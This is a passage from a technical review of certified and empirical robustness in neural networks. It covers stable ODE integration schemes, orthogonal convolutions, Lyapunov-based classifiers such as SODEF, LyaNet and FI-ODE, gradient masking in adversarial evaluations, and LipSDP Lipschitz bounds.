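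One hundred rounds are probably enough in practice, but this is not guaranteed, because the speed of convergence depends on the gaps between the singular values and on the starting vector, which are not known in advance. It is safer to finish with an upper bound. The trace of (WᵀW)^k is the sum of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so its k-th root is at least ‖W‖². In the example, k = 4 gives the fourth root of 47, or 2.6183, which is too high by about 0.01%.

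Meunier and colleagues decided against using upper bounds during training because a loose bound makes the layer contract too much. For example, an estimate of ‖W‖² that is twice the true value halves the step, and the layer then erases the direction that W stretches most wherever the units are active. The objection is much weaker for a tight bound computed once, after training.

### Leapfrog and Verlet steps

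Haber and Ruthotto proposed two schemes from mechanics for networks that conserve energy. The leapfrog scheme solves a second-order equation, d²y/dt² = σ(Ky + b), by replacing the second derivative with a difference between three successive layers:

y_(j+1) = 2y_j − y_(j−1) + h²σ(K_j y_j + b_j).

Each layer repeats the previous change of state and adds a correction, so the state has something like momentum. One suggested way to prevent runaway growth is to set K = −CᵀC, which makes the correction pull the state back. If σ is linear, the resulting oscillation neither grows nor decays as long as h‖C‖ < 2.

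The Verlet scheme applies to their paired block, in which a state y drives an auxiliary state z and z drives y in return. It updates them in turn:

z_new = z − hσ(Kᵀy + b),  y_new = y + hσ(Kz_new + b).

Forward Euler would use the old z in the second formula. This small change removes the steady growth. With one component each, K = ω, b = 0 and linear σ, substitution shows that every layer leaves the quantity

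y² + z² − hωyz

unchanged. As long as hω < 2, the state moves around an ellipse and cannot escape, at any depth. But its length varies along the ellipse, by a factor of at most √((2 + hω)/(2 − hω)). For ω = 1 this is 1.05 at h = 0.1 and 1.73 at h = 1.

With this scheme, the energy stays bounded for all h between 0 and 2, but it stays close to its true value only for small h. At h = 1.9, the squared length can vary by a factor of up to 39. Ehrhardt and colleagues, who call the scheme symplectic Euler, instead describe the energy as staying close to its true value over the whole range.

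Haber and Ruthotto passed two-component features through as many as 5,000 identical layers of each kind, and the features neither exploded nor vanished. They note that the schemes preserve the energy only if the weights do not change with depth and the steps are short. Even then, the conserved quantity in the linear example differs slightly from the original energy. A trained network normally has different weights in each layer, so it has no single energy to conserve.

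The Verlet scheme preserves volume whatever the weights are. Each half of a step adds to one part of the state a function of the other part, so its Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal and has determinant 1. The scheme is also easy to run backwards, by subtracting what each half-step added. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, point out that this saves memory in training, because the program can recompute the intermediate states instead of storing them.

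These integration schemes do not bound the Lipschitz constant of a nonlinear network. A Verlet network with short steps reproduces any amplification in the underlying flow, including the tenfold growth in the switching example. The schemes suit very deep networks that need usable gradients, but they are not enough to certify robustness.

### Letting some layers expand

A network can be 1-Lipschitz even if some of its layers are not. Celledoni and colleagues alternate layers that may expand distances with layers that contract them enough to compensate. In continuous time, if a vector field with Lipschitz constant L acts for time t₁ and one that contracts at rate μ acts for time t₂, the combined flow is 1-Lipschitz as long as Lt₁ ≤ μt₂.

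For finite steps they use the activation σ(u) = max(u, au), with a between 0 and 1, and the two layers

x − h₁Pᵀσ(Px + p)  and  x + h₂σ(Qx + q),

where P and Q are orthogonal. The first layer contracts with c = a and ℓ = 1 in the general formula for Euler steps. The second stretches distances by at most 1 + h₂. The pair is non-expansive if

(1 + h₂)√(1 − 2ah₁ + h₁²) ≤ 1.

With a set to 0.5, h₂ can be largest when h₁ is 0.5, where its limit is 0.155. Splitting each step into two shorter ones and alternating them doubles this limit to 0.31.

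The condition is stricter than necessary. The Jacobian of the first layer is I − h₁PᵀDP, where D holds slopes between a and 1. Since P is orthogonal, the eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix lie between 1 − h₁ and 1 − ah₁, so for h₁ ≤ 1 the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 − ah₁. At h₁ = 0.5 this bound is 0.75 instead of 0.866, which allows h₂ up to 0.33 without subdivision. At h₁ = 1 the published condition allows no expansion, while the sharper bound allows h₂ = 1.

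Celledoni and colleagues trained 100 ten-layer networks of each type on a toy problem with two classes of points in the plane. Alternating layers reached a median accuracy of 98% with a median total time of 1.84. Contractive layers alone reached 97.3% with a total time of 19.82. The researchers take the shorter time as a sign of a simpler solution. They also prove that compositions of expanding, contracting and length-preserving flows can approximate any continuous function in an average sense. The theorem does not apply to the constrained network, because it does not limit the total expansion.

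For CIFAR-10 they moved h₁ and h₂ back into the permitted region after every training update. But they only encouraged P and Q to be orthogonal through a loss penalty, and left the layers that increase the number of channels unconstrained. The slack in their condition absorbs some of the deviation from orthogonality. At h₁ = 0.5, singular values that are off by 10% would still leave the pair non-expansive, but at small h₁ there is almost no slack. A certificate for the trained network would therefore need the measured norms of all its layers. The paper instead reports accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

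### The cost of orthogonal convolutions

Cayley and exponential layers are simple for small dense matrices but awkward for convolutions. Subtracting a convolution's transpose, which is also a convolution, makes it skew-symmetric, but inverting I − A/2 is hard. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) solves this for circular convolutions, in which the filter wraps around from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. A Fourier transform turns such a convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency. For 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels, this replaces the inversion of one matrix of size 65,536 with the inversion of 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, which reduces the work by a factor of about a million.

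*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) uses the exponential, which needs no inverse. It adds up the series

x + Ax + A²x/2! + A³x/3! + …

by applying the convolution repeatedly, and stops after a finite number of terms. The result is then only approximately orthogonal, and the paper derives a bound on the error. For an eigenvalue iω, the error after k terms is at most ω^k/k!. Stopping after two terms gives x + Ax, which is the forward Euler step again, with its factor of 1.41 at ω = 1. Six terms reduce the factor to 1.0009, or 1.03 over 30 layers. At ω = 4, however, six terms still stretch lengths by a factor of 4.1, so the method also has to keep the norm of A small. A strict certificate has to include the remaining error in L.

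Each extra term requires another convolution. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) reduces training time by computing the gradient for the weights with a single convolution, however many the forward pass uses. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) shows how to compute the exponential of the filter itself once, instead of repeating the series for every image, and *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, includes the same result. However, six terms turn a 3 × 3 filter into an 11 × 11 one, and standard software runs fastest with small filters, so the practical gain is limited.

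The convex potential layer needs neither an inverse nor a series. Meunier and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. Their smallest convex potential network took 22 seconds and their largest took 163. A Cayley network took 31 seconds, and exponential networks with 10 and 20 layers took 33 and 52. Because the architectures differ, these timings show only that the layer is fast enough to be practical.

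### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Rounding to single precision introduces a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a computed Cayley matrix is not exactly orthogonal. Rounding also makes the output jump by tiny amounts as the input changes, so the computed network has no useful Lipschitz constant at the smallest scales.

An additive allowance takes care of this. Suppose that for every input the computed scores lie within Euclidean distance e of the exact ones. Rounding can then distort the lead over a rival class by up to √2·e at the original image and by as much again at the perturbed one. The certified radius falls from m/(√2·L) to

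m/(√2·L) − 2e/L.

With L = 1, a margin of 0.8 and e = 0.0001, the certified radius of 0.57 shrinks by 0.0002. Meunier and colleagues do not allow for rounding error, though doing so at single precision would probably change few of their certificates. At half precision, each operation can have a relative error of up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so rounding can take up much more of the margin. A rigorous value of e requires a bound on the rounding error in every layer.

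## Lyapunov functions and stable equilibria in classifiers

A contracting flow carries every input towards the same equilibrium, but a classifier has to keep classes apart. Several research groups have therefore tried flows with a separate stable equilibrium for each class. If a perturbation slightly shifts the features of a cat image, the flow should bring them back to the "cat" equilibrium before the network classifies the image.

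### Two tests for a stable equilibrium

Lyapunov's direct method proves the stability of an equilibrium z* of dz/dt = f(z) without solving the equation. It requires a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at z*, positive around it and never increasing along trajectories. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate ∇V(z)ᵀf(z), so the last condition holds near z* if this expression is never positive there. If it is negative everywhere near z* except at z* itself, nearby trajectories also converge to z*. If dV/dt ≤ −κV for some κ > 0, V decays at least as fast as e^(−κt).

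An equilibrium z* is asymptotically stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian at z* have negative real parts, and this test does not require a Lyapunov function V. The test is valid because the Jacobian is constant at an equilibrium of a time-invariant equation. Along a moving trajectory the Jacobian can change, and the switching example showed that negative real parts then do not guarantee stability.

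Consider a flow with two classes and a single feature:

dz/dt = z − z³.

Its equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − 3z², which equals −2 at ±1 and +1 at 0, so the outer two equilibria are stable and the middle one is not. For the direct method at z* = 1, take V = (z − 1)². Then

dV/dt = −2z(1 + z)(z − 1)²,

which is negative for all positive z except 1. Every trajectory that starts with V < 1, that is, between 0 and 2, therefore converges to 1. The full region of attraction, the set of all starting states that end up at the equilibrium, consists of all positive z.

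The eigenvalue test doesn't give such a region. In the equation dz/dt = −z + z³/r², only trajectories that start within r of 0 return to it. The derivative at 0 is −1 for every r, so the equilibrium passes the test whether r is 0.001 or 1,000.

The two-class flow never changes the sign of z, so a classifier that uses the sign of z at the end gives the same answers as one that uses it at the start. A feature that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998 by time T = 5, but if an attacker moves the starting value to −0.1, it reaches −0.998 and the network misclassifies the input with high confidence. In higher dimensions, training can shape the regions of attraction and so move the decision boundary. Robustness then depends on how far the features of real images lie from the edges of those regions.

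The flow amplifies small differences near an edge. By T = 5, it stretches them by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148 around z = 0 and shrinks them by a factor of about 22,000 around z = 1. This shrinking also makes an attacker's gradients nearly vanish near the equilibria, even if an adversarial example lies just across the edge.

### SODEF

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into a network called SODEF. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a feature vector z(0), a neural ODE carries it to z(T), and a fixed linear layer computes the class scores. The linear layer has one unit vector per class, chosen to point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two of these vectors is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees.

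Training minimises the sum of four terms, where J is the Jacobian of f at z(0):

- the usual classification loss;
- ‖f(z(0))‖, which is small if the features start near an equilibrium;
- 0.05·exp(ΣJᵢᵢ), which favours negative diagonal entries;
- 0.05·exp(Σᵢ(Σ_(j≠i)|Jᵢⱼ| − |Jᵢᵢ|)), which favours diagonal entries larger than the rest of their rows.

If every diagonal entry of a matrix is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, all eigenvalues have negative real parts. Checking this condition takes much less computation than finding the eigenvalues.

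The loss encourages the condition but does not guarantee it, because it sums over the rows. For example, the matrix [−5, 0; 0, 1] has an unstable eigenvalue of +1, yet its two stability penalties come to only about 0.001. Training seems to have done better in practice. Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues at z(0), and all were in the left half-plane, whereas an ordinary neural ODE had many in the right half-plane.

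The condition also cannot hold throughout the feature space, because each class has its own equilibrium. It is the strict form of the earlier row condition for contraction in the maximum norm, and a contracting system can have only one equilibrium.

Kang and colleagues prove that the features of real images cannot all be stable equilibria if they fill an open region, because f and its Jacobian would then be zero throughout that region. They instead construct a field in which each class has at least one stable equilibrium and f is small on average. The field is f(z) = −β(z − z_c), where z_c is a chosen point for class c and β is small. A small β makes the field correct perturbations slowly, removing only 5% of one when β = 0.01 and T = 5.

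### How SODEF fared

With T = 5, SODEF correctly classified 95.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 55.59% under PGD with radius 0.1, while the same network without the ODE fell to 3.09% under attack. But each of the attack's 20 steps was as large as the radius, so the attack could hardly refine its search. On MNIST, SODEF correctly classified 99.44% of clean images and 45.25% under PGD with radius 0.3.

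The test with AutoAttack reveals more because it varied the integration time. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and Square Attack uses no gradients.

| Integration time T | Clean | APGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack (all four attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10% | 3.52% | 73.95% | 0.10% |
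| 5 | 95.05% | 8.59% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 95.00% | 12.59% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 94.92% | 73.05% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 95.10% | 92.41% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
| 10 | 95.02% | 92.67% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

Between T = 6 and T = 8, accuracy under APGD rises by 80 points, while accuracy under Square Attack barely changes. At T = 8, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy more than APGD, which does. This is the usual sign of gradient masking. The masking may arise as it does in the two-class flow, where each extra unit of time near a stable equilibrium shrinks the gradient by a constant factor. The jump in accuracy under APGD is probably due more to shrinking gradients than to a loss of adversarial examples, though Square Attack may be too weak to find the examples that APGD found at shorter times. Testing the T = 8 network on the images that fooled the T = 5 network would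 help settle the question.

Two transfer tests by the same researchers gave conflicting results. In one, images crafted with PGD on a network without an ODE reduced SODEF's accuracy to 34%, well below the 55.59% under direct attack. Kang and colleagues accept masking as a possible reason. In the other, direct attacks were stronger, reducing accuracy to 29.2%, compared with 43.9% and 51.3% for images from two substitute networks. But that test used a simplified SODEF with a linear flow, dz/dt = −CCᵀz. The independent evaluation described earlier gives further reason to distrust the high scores, because it found that SODEF on top of a TRADES classifier was less robust than the classifier alone.

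The linear version is guaranteed to be stable for any invertible C, but it sends all ten classes to the same equilibrium, the origin. Accuracy under PGD fell from 29.2% to 18.8% when the researchers dropped the stability constraint, and to 5.6% when they kept the stable flow but let training adjust the final layer, so in this experiment the widely spaced class vectors mattered more than the stability.

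### From pixels to features

SODEF's stability argument starts at z(0), the features that enter the ODE, but an attacker changes the pixels. If the image network before the ODE amplifies a perturbation by a factor of 100, a change of 0.005 in the image can move the features by 0.5, possibly out of the region of attraction. When Kang and colleagues applied FGSM directly to the features with a radius of 0.5, accuracy was 59.9% for SODEF, 18.5% for an ordinary neural ODE and 0% for a network without an ODE. The flow seems to absorb some disturbance of the features, at least against a one-step attack. The corresponding pixel change depends on the image network, and the researchers concede that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to derive.

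### LyaNet

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, removed the image network's influence on the starting point. Every image starts from the same state, η(0) = 0, and enters the equation as a parameter instead:

dη/dt = f(η, x, t).

For an image x with label y, they take V to be the classification loss that the network would incur if it stopped at the state η. This ties stability to the right answer, because V is lowest where the network is confident of the correct class. The training loss penalises violations of exponential decay:

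max(0, ∇V(η)ᵀf(η, x, t) + κV(η)).

If this penalty is zero along a trajectory, the classification loss falls at least as fast as e^(−κt). A perturbation of x changes f, and so it can change dV/dt. Suppose that it does so by at most Lε, where ε is the largest change to any pixel, and that the decay condition holds at every state. Then dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε, and solving this inequality up to t = 1 gives

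V(1) ≤ δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)),

where δ bounds the final loss on the clean image. The answer is certainly correct if V(1) < log 2, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. For δ = 0.1 and κ = 5, covering perturbations of 8/255 requires L to be less than about 95. A larger κ appears to help, but it also demands a faster flow, which tends to raise L. LyaNet's training does nothing to limit L, so the formula gives no certificate for the networks in the experiments.

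The decay condition is also hard to guarantee. The theorem applies only to training images, and only if the penalty reaches exactly zero. One training method samples hidden states at random, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found that 500 samples were enough to estimate the average penalty in 100 dimensions. But a cube in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, so even when the average is low, almost all of the space remains unchecked. A second method, for larger states, checks the condition only along the clean image's path, although the robustness bound requires it along the perturbed path.

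Only the version trained with random samples gained much robustness. The table shows its accuracy on clean images and then under a ten-step PGD attack with radius 8/255.

| Data | Ordinary neural ODE | LyaNet |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 91.3% / 22.1% | 92.1% / 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% / 24.3% | 82.8% / 41.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4% / 7.2% | 58.9% / 8.9% |

The advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbations of about 0.5, at 61.8% against 61.1%. The CIFAR-100 figures may contain a copying error, since the paper's table gives an ordinary ResNet-18 exactly the same clean and PGD error rates as LyaNet. On all three datasets, the path-based version was slightly less accurate under the 8/255 attack than its counterpart with ordinary training. The researchers suspect its time steps were too coarse. They did not run a gradient-free attack, which is needed to check a ten-step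 PGD result on a flow with strong decay.

### Equilibrium models and AROS

Deep equilibrium models output a state that one layer leaves unchanged, z = g(z, x), instead of following a trajectory. Because such a fixed point can attract nearby states, researchers expected these models to resist small perturbations. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that experiments contradicted this expectation, and that evaluations with inexact gradients had raised concerns about gradient masking.

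A one-line example shows why an attracting fixed point is not enough. Repeating z ← 0.99z + x brings every starting state to 100x. The fixed point is stable, but it moves by 100 times any change in x. Stability protects against a disturbance of z, while the attacker disturbs x. (Monotone equilibrium networks, a later topic, restrict g so that the fixed point exists and is unique.)

Chu and colleagues proposed a Lyapunov-stable version, LyaDEQ, in 2024. It adds a module built from an input-convex network, which has a convex output by construction, and learns a Lyapunov function along with the model. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, compared it with other stability-based classifiers on a different task, deciding whether an image belongs to any of the training classes at all. They also introduced their own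 detector, AROS, which they built in three steps:

1. They trained a large image network on adversarial examples and used its features.
2. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and drew unlikely points from it to stand in for foreign images.
3. They trained a neural ODE with T = 5 and a final layer with orthogonal weights to separate real features from these artificial ones, using SODEF's stability penalties.

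As printed, their loss contains exp(−ΣJᵢᵢ), which rewards positive diagonal entries and therefore instability. The sign is probably a misprint, since it is the opposite of SODEF's and contradicts their explanation.

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random foreign image a higher "foreign" score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, before and after 1,000 steps of PGD with radius 8/255. Each classifier's results use whichever of three standard scoring rules did best under attack.

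| Model | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial training | 82.4% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | 83.8% | 14.2% |
| LyaDEQ | 79.1% | 56.9% |
| SODEF | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |

LyaDEQ is therefore only slightly better than guessing under attack. AROS scored 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under an adaptive version of it. With ImageNet as the familiar data and texture photographs as the foreign data, AROS scored 78.3% on clean images and 69.2% under PGD with radius 4/255.

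Under PGD, AROS fell to 17.6% without the stability penalties, compared with 56.7% without adversarial training and 67.3% without the orthogonal layer. This seems to support the stability argument strongly, but gradient masking could produce the same pattern, because the penalties also shrink the gradients that PGD follows. The AutoAttack result is evidence against severe masking, since AutoAttack normally includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A useful further check would be to generate adversarial images against the version without the penalties and test them on the full AROS. All of these figures are empirical, and the size of the regions of attraction around the two kinds of equilibrium remains unknown.

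### Certifying a whole boundary

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) answered the objection about unknown regions in *FI-ODE* by choosing the region first. (Yujia Huang is not the Huang of the SONet paper.) A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that enters it ever leaves. For a classifier, the set that should be forward invariant is the region of states where the correct class has the highest score.

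The state η in their network is a list of class probabilities. All images start from equal probabilities, and the image x again enters as a parameter. For a label y, they define

V(η) = 1 − (η_y − max over i ≠ y of ηᵢ),

which is 0 when the network is certain of the right class and 1 on the decision boundary. A trajectory can't cross the boundary outwards if V never increases there, so only the boundary needs checking. To allow for a perturbation of Euclidean length ε, they require

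∇V(η)ᵀf(η, x) ≤ −ε·L_V·L_f at every point of the boundary,

where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_f that of f with respect to the image. Changing the image by ε can raise the left-hand side by at most ε·L_V·L_f, so it stays at or below zero. Here L_V = √2, and orthogonal layers keep L_f at 1. For ε = 0.141, the flow for the clean image must therefore increase the correct class's lead at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary.

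Training uses LyaNet's penalty to encourage this and concentrates the samples in the region that matters for the certificate. Verification is a separate step, in which a program evaluates the inequality on a grid chosen so that every boundary point lies within 1/N of a grid point in each coordinate. The Lipschitz constants bound how much the left-hand side can change between grid points. If the inequality holds at every grid point by a margin larger than this bound, it holds everywhere on the boundary.

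On MNIST, this gave 99.35% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 95.75% at radius 0.1 and 81.65% at radius 0.2. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at radius 0.141.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| LyaNet with a limit on the Lipschitz constant | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| LyaNet with the new sampling only | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
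| Full FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

LyaNet with the new sampling did best under attack but had no certified images, because without a limit on the Lipschitz constant L_f the required inequality becomes too strict to satisfy. It may well be the most robust of the four, but this evidence is not enough to tell. Most of the certified accuracy comes from limiting the Lipschitz constant, and the new sampling adds less than a percentage point. The full network's true robust accuracy lies between 42.27% and 67.45%.

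In a control problem with fewer dimensions, the method closed this gap. The researchers trained a controller to keep a simulated Segway, a self-balancing vehicle, within a safe set of states while an adversary altered its physical parameters by up to 2%. They tested it from 1,000 starting states chosen to be difficult. Basic LyaNet training kept 90.2% of trajectories safe with the normal parameters and 52.6% with altered ones, and gave no certificate. The full method kept every trajectory safe in both cases and certified the whole set.

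Grids become impractical as the number of classes grows. With a spacing of 1/20, a full grid over the probabilities of ten classes has about ten million points, and one over 100 classes has more than 10²², though only some of these points are needed to cover the decision boundary. *FI-ODE* lists higher-dimensional neural ODEs as future work. The certificate also covers only the exact flow, not the solver's steps.

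In their 2025 review, Ehrhardt and colleagues use Lyapunov stability for a different purpose, to learn models of physical systems that are already known to be stable. For robust image classification, they use non-expansive networks, whose Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius without the need to find a region of attraction.

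## Input-output stability: gain bounds from matrix inequalities

The input-output theory that Zames and Sandberg developed in the 1960s needs only a gain γ such that ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ for every input signal u and its output y, whereas Lyapunov's method requires knowledge of a system's internal state and its equilibria. For neural networks, input-output theory leads to much tighter Lipschitz bounds than the product of layer norms, and to layers that satisfy such a bound for any weights.

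### The small-gain theorem

Gains are useful for analyzing systems connected in a feedback loop. By the small-gain theorem, if two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ form a loop and γ₁γ₂ < 1, the whole loop has finite gain.

For example, suppose that a machine has gain 0.5 and a controller feeds 0.8 times the machine's output back into it one time step later:

y_t = 0.5(u_t + 0.8·y_(t−1)).

The delay does not make the signal larger, so ‖y‖ ≤ 0.5‖u‖ + 0.4‖y‖, which gives ‖y‖ ≤ (0.5/0.6)‖u‖ ≈ 0.83‖u‖. Subtracting 0.4‖y‖ from both sides requires ‖y‖ to be finite, so the proof uses signals cut off at some time and then lets that time grow. If the controller multiplies by 3 instead of 0.8, each trip round the loop multiplies the signal by 1.5, and the output grows without limit.

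The argument uses only the controller's gain, so the controller can be a neural network. With this machine, the loop is stable if the network's gain is below 2. But if the only available bound on the gain is twice the true value, the test may fail even when the loop is stable.

### Dissipation inequalities

Jan Willems connected gains with Lyapunov functions in 1972. A system is dissipative if its state x has a storage function V(x) ≥ 0 such that

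V(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t) ≤ s_t.

V measures stored energy, and the supply rate s_t is the energy the environment provides at time t. Setting s_t to zero recovers the discrete-time Lyapunov condition, as Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2020) note in *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*.

To prove a gain of at most γ, take s_t = γ²‖u_t‖² − ‖y_t‖² and add up the inequality over all time steps. The intermediate values of V cancel, leaving

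Σ‖y_t‖² ≤ γ²Σ‖u_t‖² + V(x_0).

If V(x_0) = 0, the gain is at most γ. In the feedback loop above, the state is the previous output, and V = ⅔·y_(t−1)² satisfies the inequality with γ = 5/6, the same 0.83 as before.

### Why the product of layer norms is loose

A feedforward network has no memory, so it handles each element of an input sequence separately. If its Lipschitz constant is L, then Σ‖F(u_t) − F(v_t)‖² ≤ L²Σ‖u_t − v_t‖² for any two sequences. No smaller constant works, because the two sequences may differ in just one element. The network's incremental gain therefore equals its Lipschitz constant.

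The usual bound on L multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. A network with one input and two hidden units shows what goes wrong:

f(x) = σ(x + b₁) − σ(x + b₂),

where the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1. The first weight matrix, W₀ = [1; 1], copies x into both units and has norm √2. The second, W₁ = [1, −1], subtracts one unit from the other and also has norm √2. Their product is 2.

But W₁ stretches most in the direction (1, −1), and W₀ produces only vectors in the direction (1, 1), which W₁ maps to zero. The activation can change the direction by giving the units different slopes d₁ and d₂. The slope of f is then d₁ − d₂, which lies between −1 and 1. With ReLU, it reaches 1 or −1 whenever b₁ ≠ b₂, so 1 is the smallest bound that holds for all biases.

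### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, found such bounds automatically with a method they called LipSDP. It replaces each activation with an inequality. Take two inputs to the network, and let uᵢ be the difference between the two arguments of unit i and sᵢ the difference between its two outputs. If the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, then sᵢ is uᵢ times a number between 0 and 1, so

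sᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0.

For slopes between α and β, the corresponding constraint is (sᵢ − αuᵢ)(βuᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0.

Consider a network W₁σ(W₀x + b) with one hidden layer, and let v be the difference between the two inputs, so that u = W₀v. The outputs differ by W₁s. Now suppose that some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, the multipliers, satisfy

L²‖v‖² − ‖W₁s‖² ≥ 2Σλᵢsᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ)

for all vectors v and s. For any s that the activations can produce, the right-hand side is at least zero, so ‖W₁s‖ ≤ L‖v‖ and L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

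Both sides are quadratic in v and s, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, it reads

[L²I, −W₀ᵀΛ; −ΛW₀, 2Λ − W₁ᵀW₁] ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The entries are linear in L² and Λ. Finding the smallest L² is therefore a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve to the global minimum.

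A step called the Schur complement makes the inequality easier to handle by eliminating v. For fixed s, the worst case is v = W₀ᵀΛs/L². Substituting it leaves

2Λ − W₁ᵀW₁ − (1/L²)ΛW₀W₀ᵀΛ ⪰ 0.

In the two-unit example, take the same multiplier λ for both units. The matrix is then

2λI − [1, −1; −1, 1] − (λ²/L²)[1, 1; 1, 1].

Its eigenvalue for (1, −1) is 2λ − 2, so λ must be at least 1. Its eigenvalue for (1, 1) is 2λ − 2λ²/L², so L² must be at least λ. The smallest bound is therefore L = 1, at λ = 1. Unequal multipliers cannot give a smaller bound, because f has a slope of 1 for some biases.

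With λ = 1, the whole proof fits into one identity:

(s₁ − s₂)² = v² − (v − s₁ − s₂)² − 2s₁(v − s₁) − 2s₂(v − s₂).

Each term subtracted from v² is at least zero, so the output never changes by more than the input. If this network controls the machine with gain 0.5, the product of norms gives a loop gain of 1, but the small-gain theorem requires a loop gain below 1. The LipSDP bound gives a loop gain of 0.5, which proves stability.

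LipSDP does not use the biases, so it can still overestimate L for a particular network. For example, if σ is ReLU, the network σ(x) − σ(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP gives 2, because both units could be active at once if the biases were different.

Fazlyab and colleagues checked their bounds against the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on L. That norm is a lower bound only if some input gives every unit a slope of 1. In the last example it is 2, twice the true L. Their bounds for MNIST networks with five hidden layers came close to this norm, so the bounds were nearly the best possible for arbitrary biases, but not necessarily close to the true L of those networks.

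### Which multipliers are valid

The original paper offered three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per unit, and LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that the bounds from LipSDP-Network can be false, although it was supposed to be the most accurate version.

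The extra multipliers rely on the claim that

(s₁ − s₂)((u₁ − u₂) − (s₁ − s₂)) ≥ 0

for any two units with the same activation. The slope restriction applies to two points on the activation's graph, whereas this inequality involves four, two for each unit. Suppose that the argument of one ReLU unit goes from −1.5 to 0 and that of another goes from 0 to 1. Then u = (1.5, 1) and s = (0, 1), so the left-hand side is −1 · 1.5 = −1.5.

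Pauli and colleagues' counterexample for a whole network is the two-unit function above, with tanh, b₁ = 1, b₂ = −1 and a constant subtracted. Its graph resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. The pairwise multiplier corresponds to the matrix Λ = [1, −1; −1, 1], which gives ΛW₀ = 0. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive L as a Lipschitz bound, even though the function's steepest slope is about 0.93.

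The matrix Λ therefore has to be diagonal with no negative entries. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses this restriction to avoid the known counterexamples, and LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer satisfy it. The error also undermines one argument for the pairwise version, which is that its bounds were very close to the lower bound in experiments. This closeness is not evidence of accuracy if the method can produce bounds below the true value.

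### Larger networks

A deeper network has a matrix inequality with one block of rows for the input and one for each hidden layer. The computation soon becomes slow. With LipSDP-Neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units, but 12 minutes for one of 3,000 units. A network with 500 layers of 100 units each also took about 12 minutes, but they had to split it into five-layer pieces and multiply the bounds of the pieces. Splitting brings back some of the looseness that LipSDP was meant to remove.

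Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, and several groups have exploited this. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. It also offers a parameter for tightening the bound, but according to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), the only valid value is zero.

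Xu and Sivaranjani process the network one layer at a time. Number the weight matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, let Δᵢ be the difference between two inputs after layer i, and start from M₀ = I. For each hidden layer, choose a diagonal matrix Λᵢ and compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

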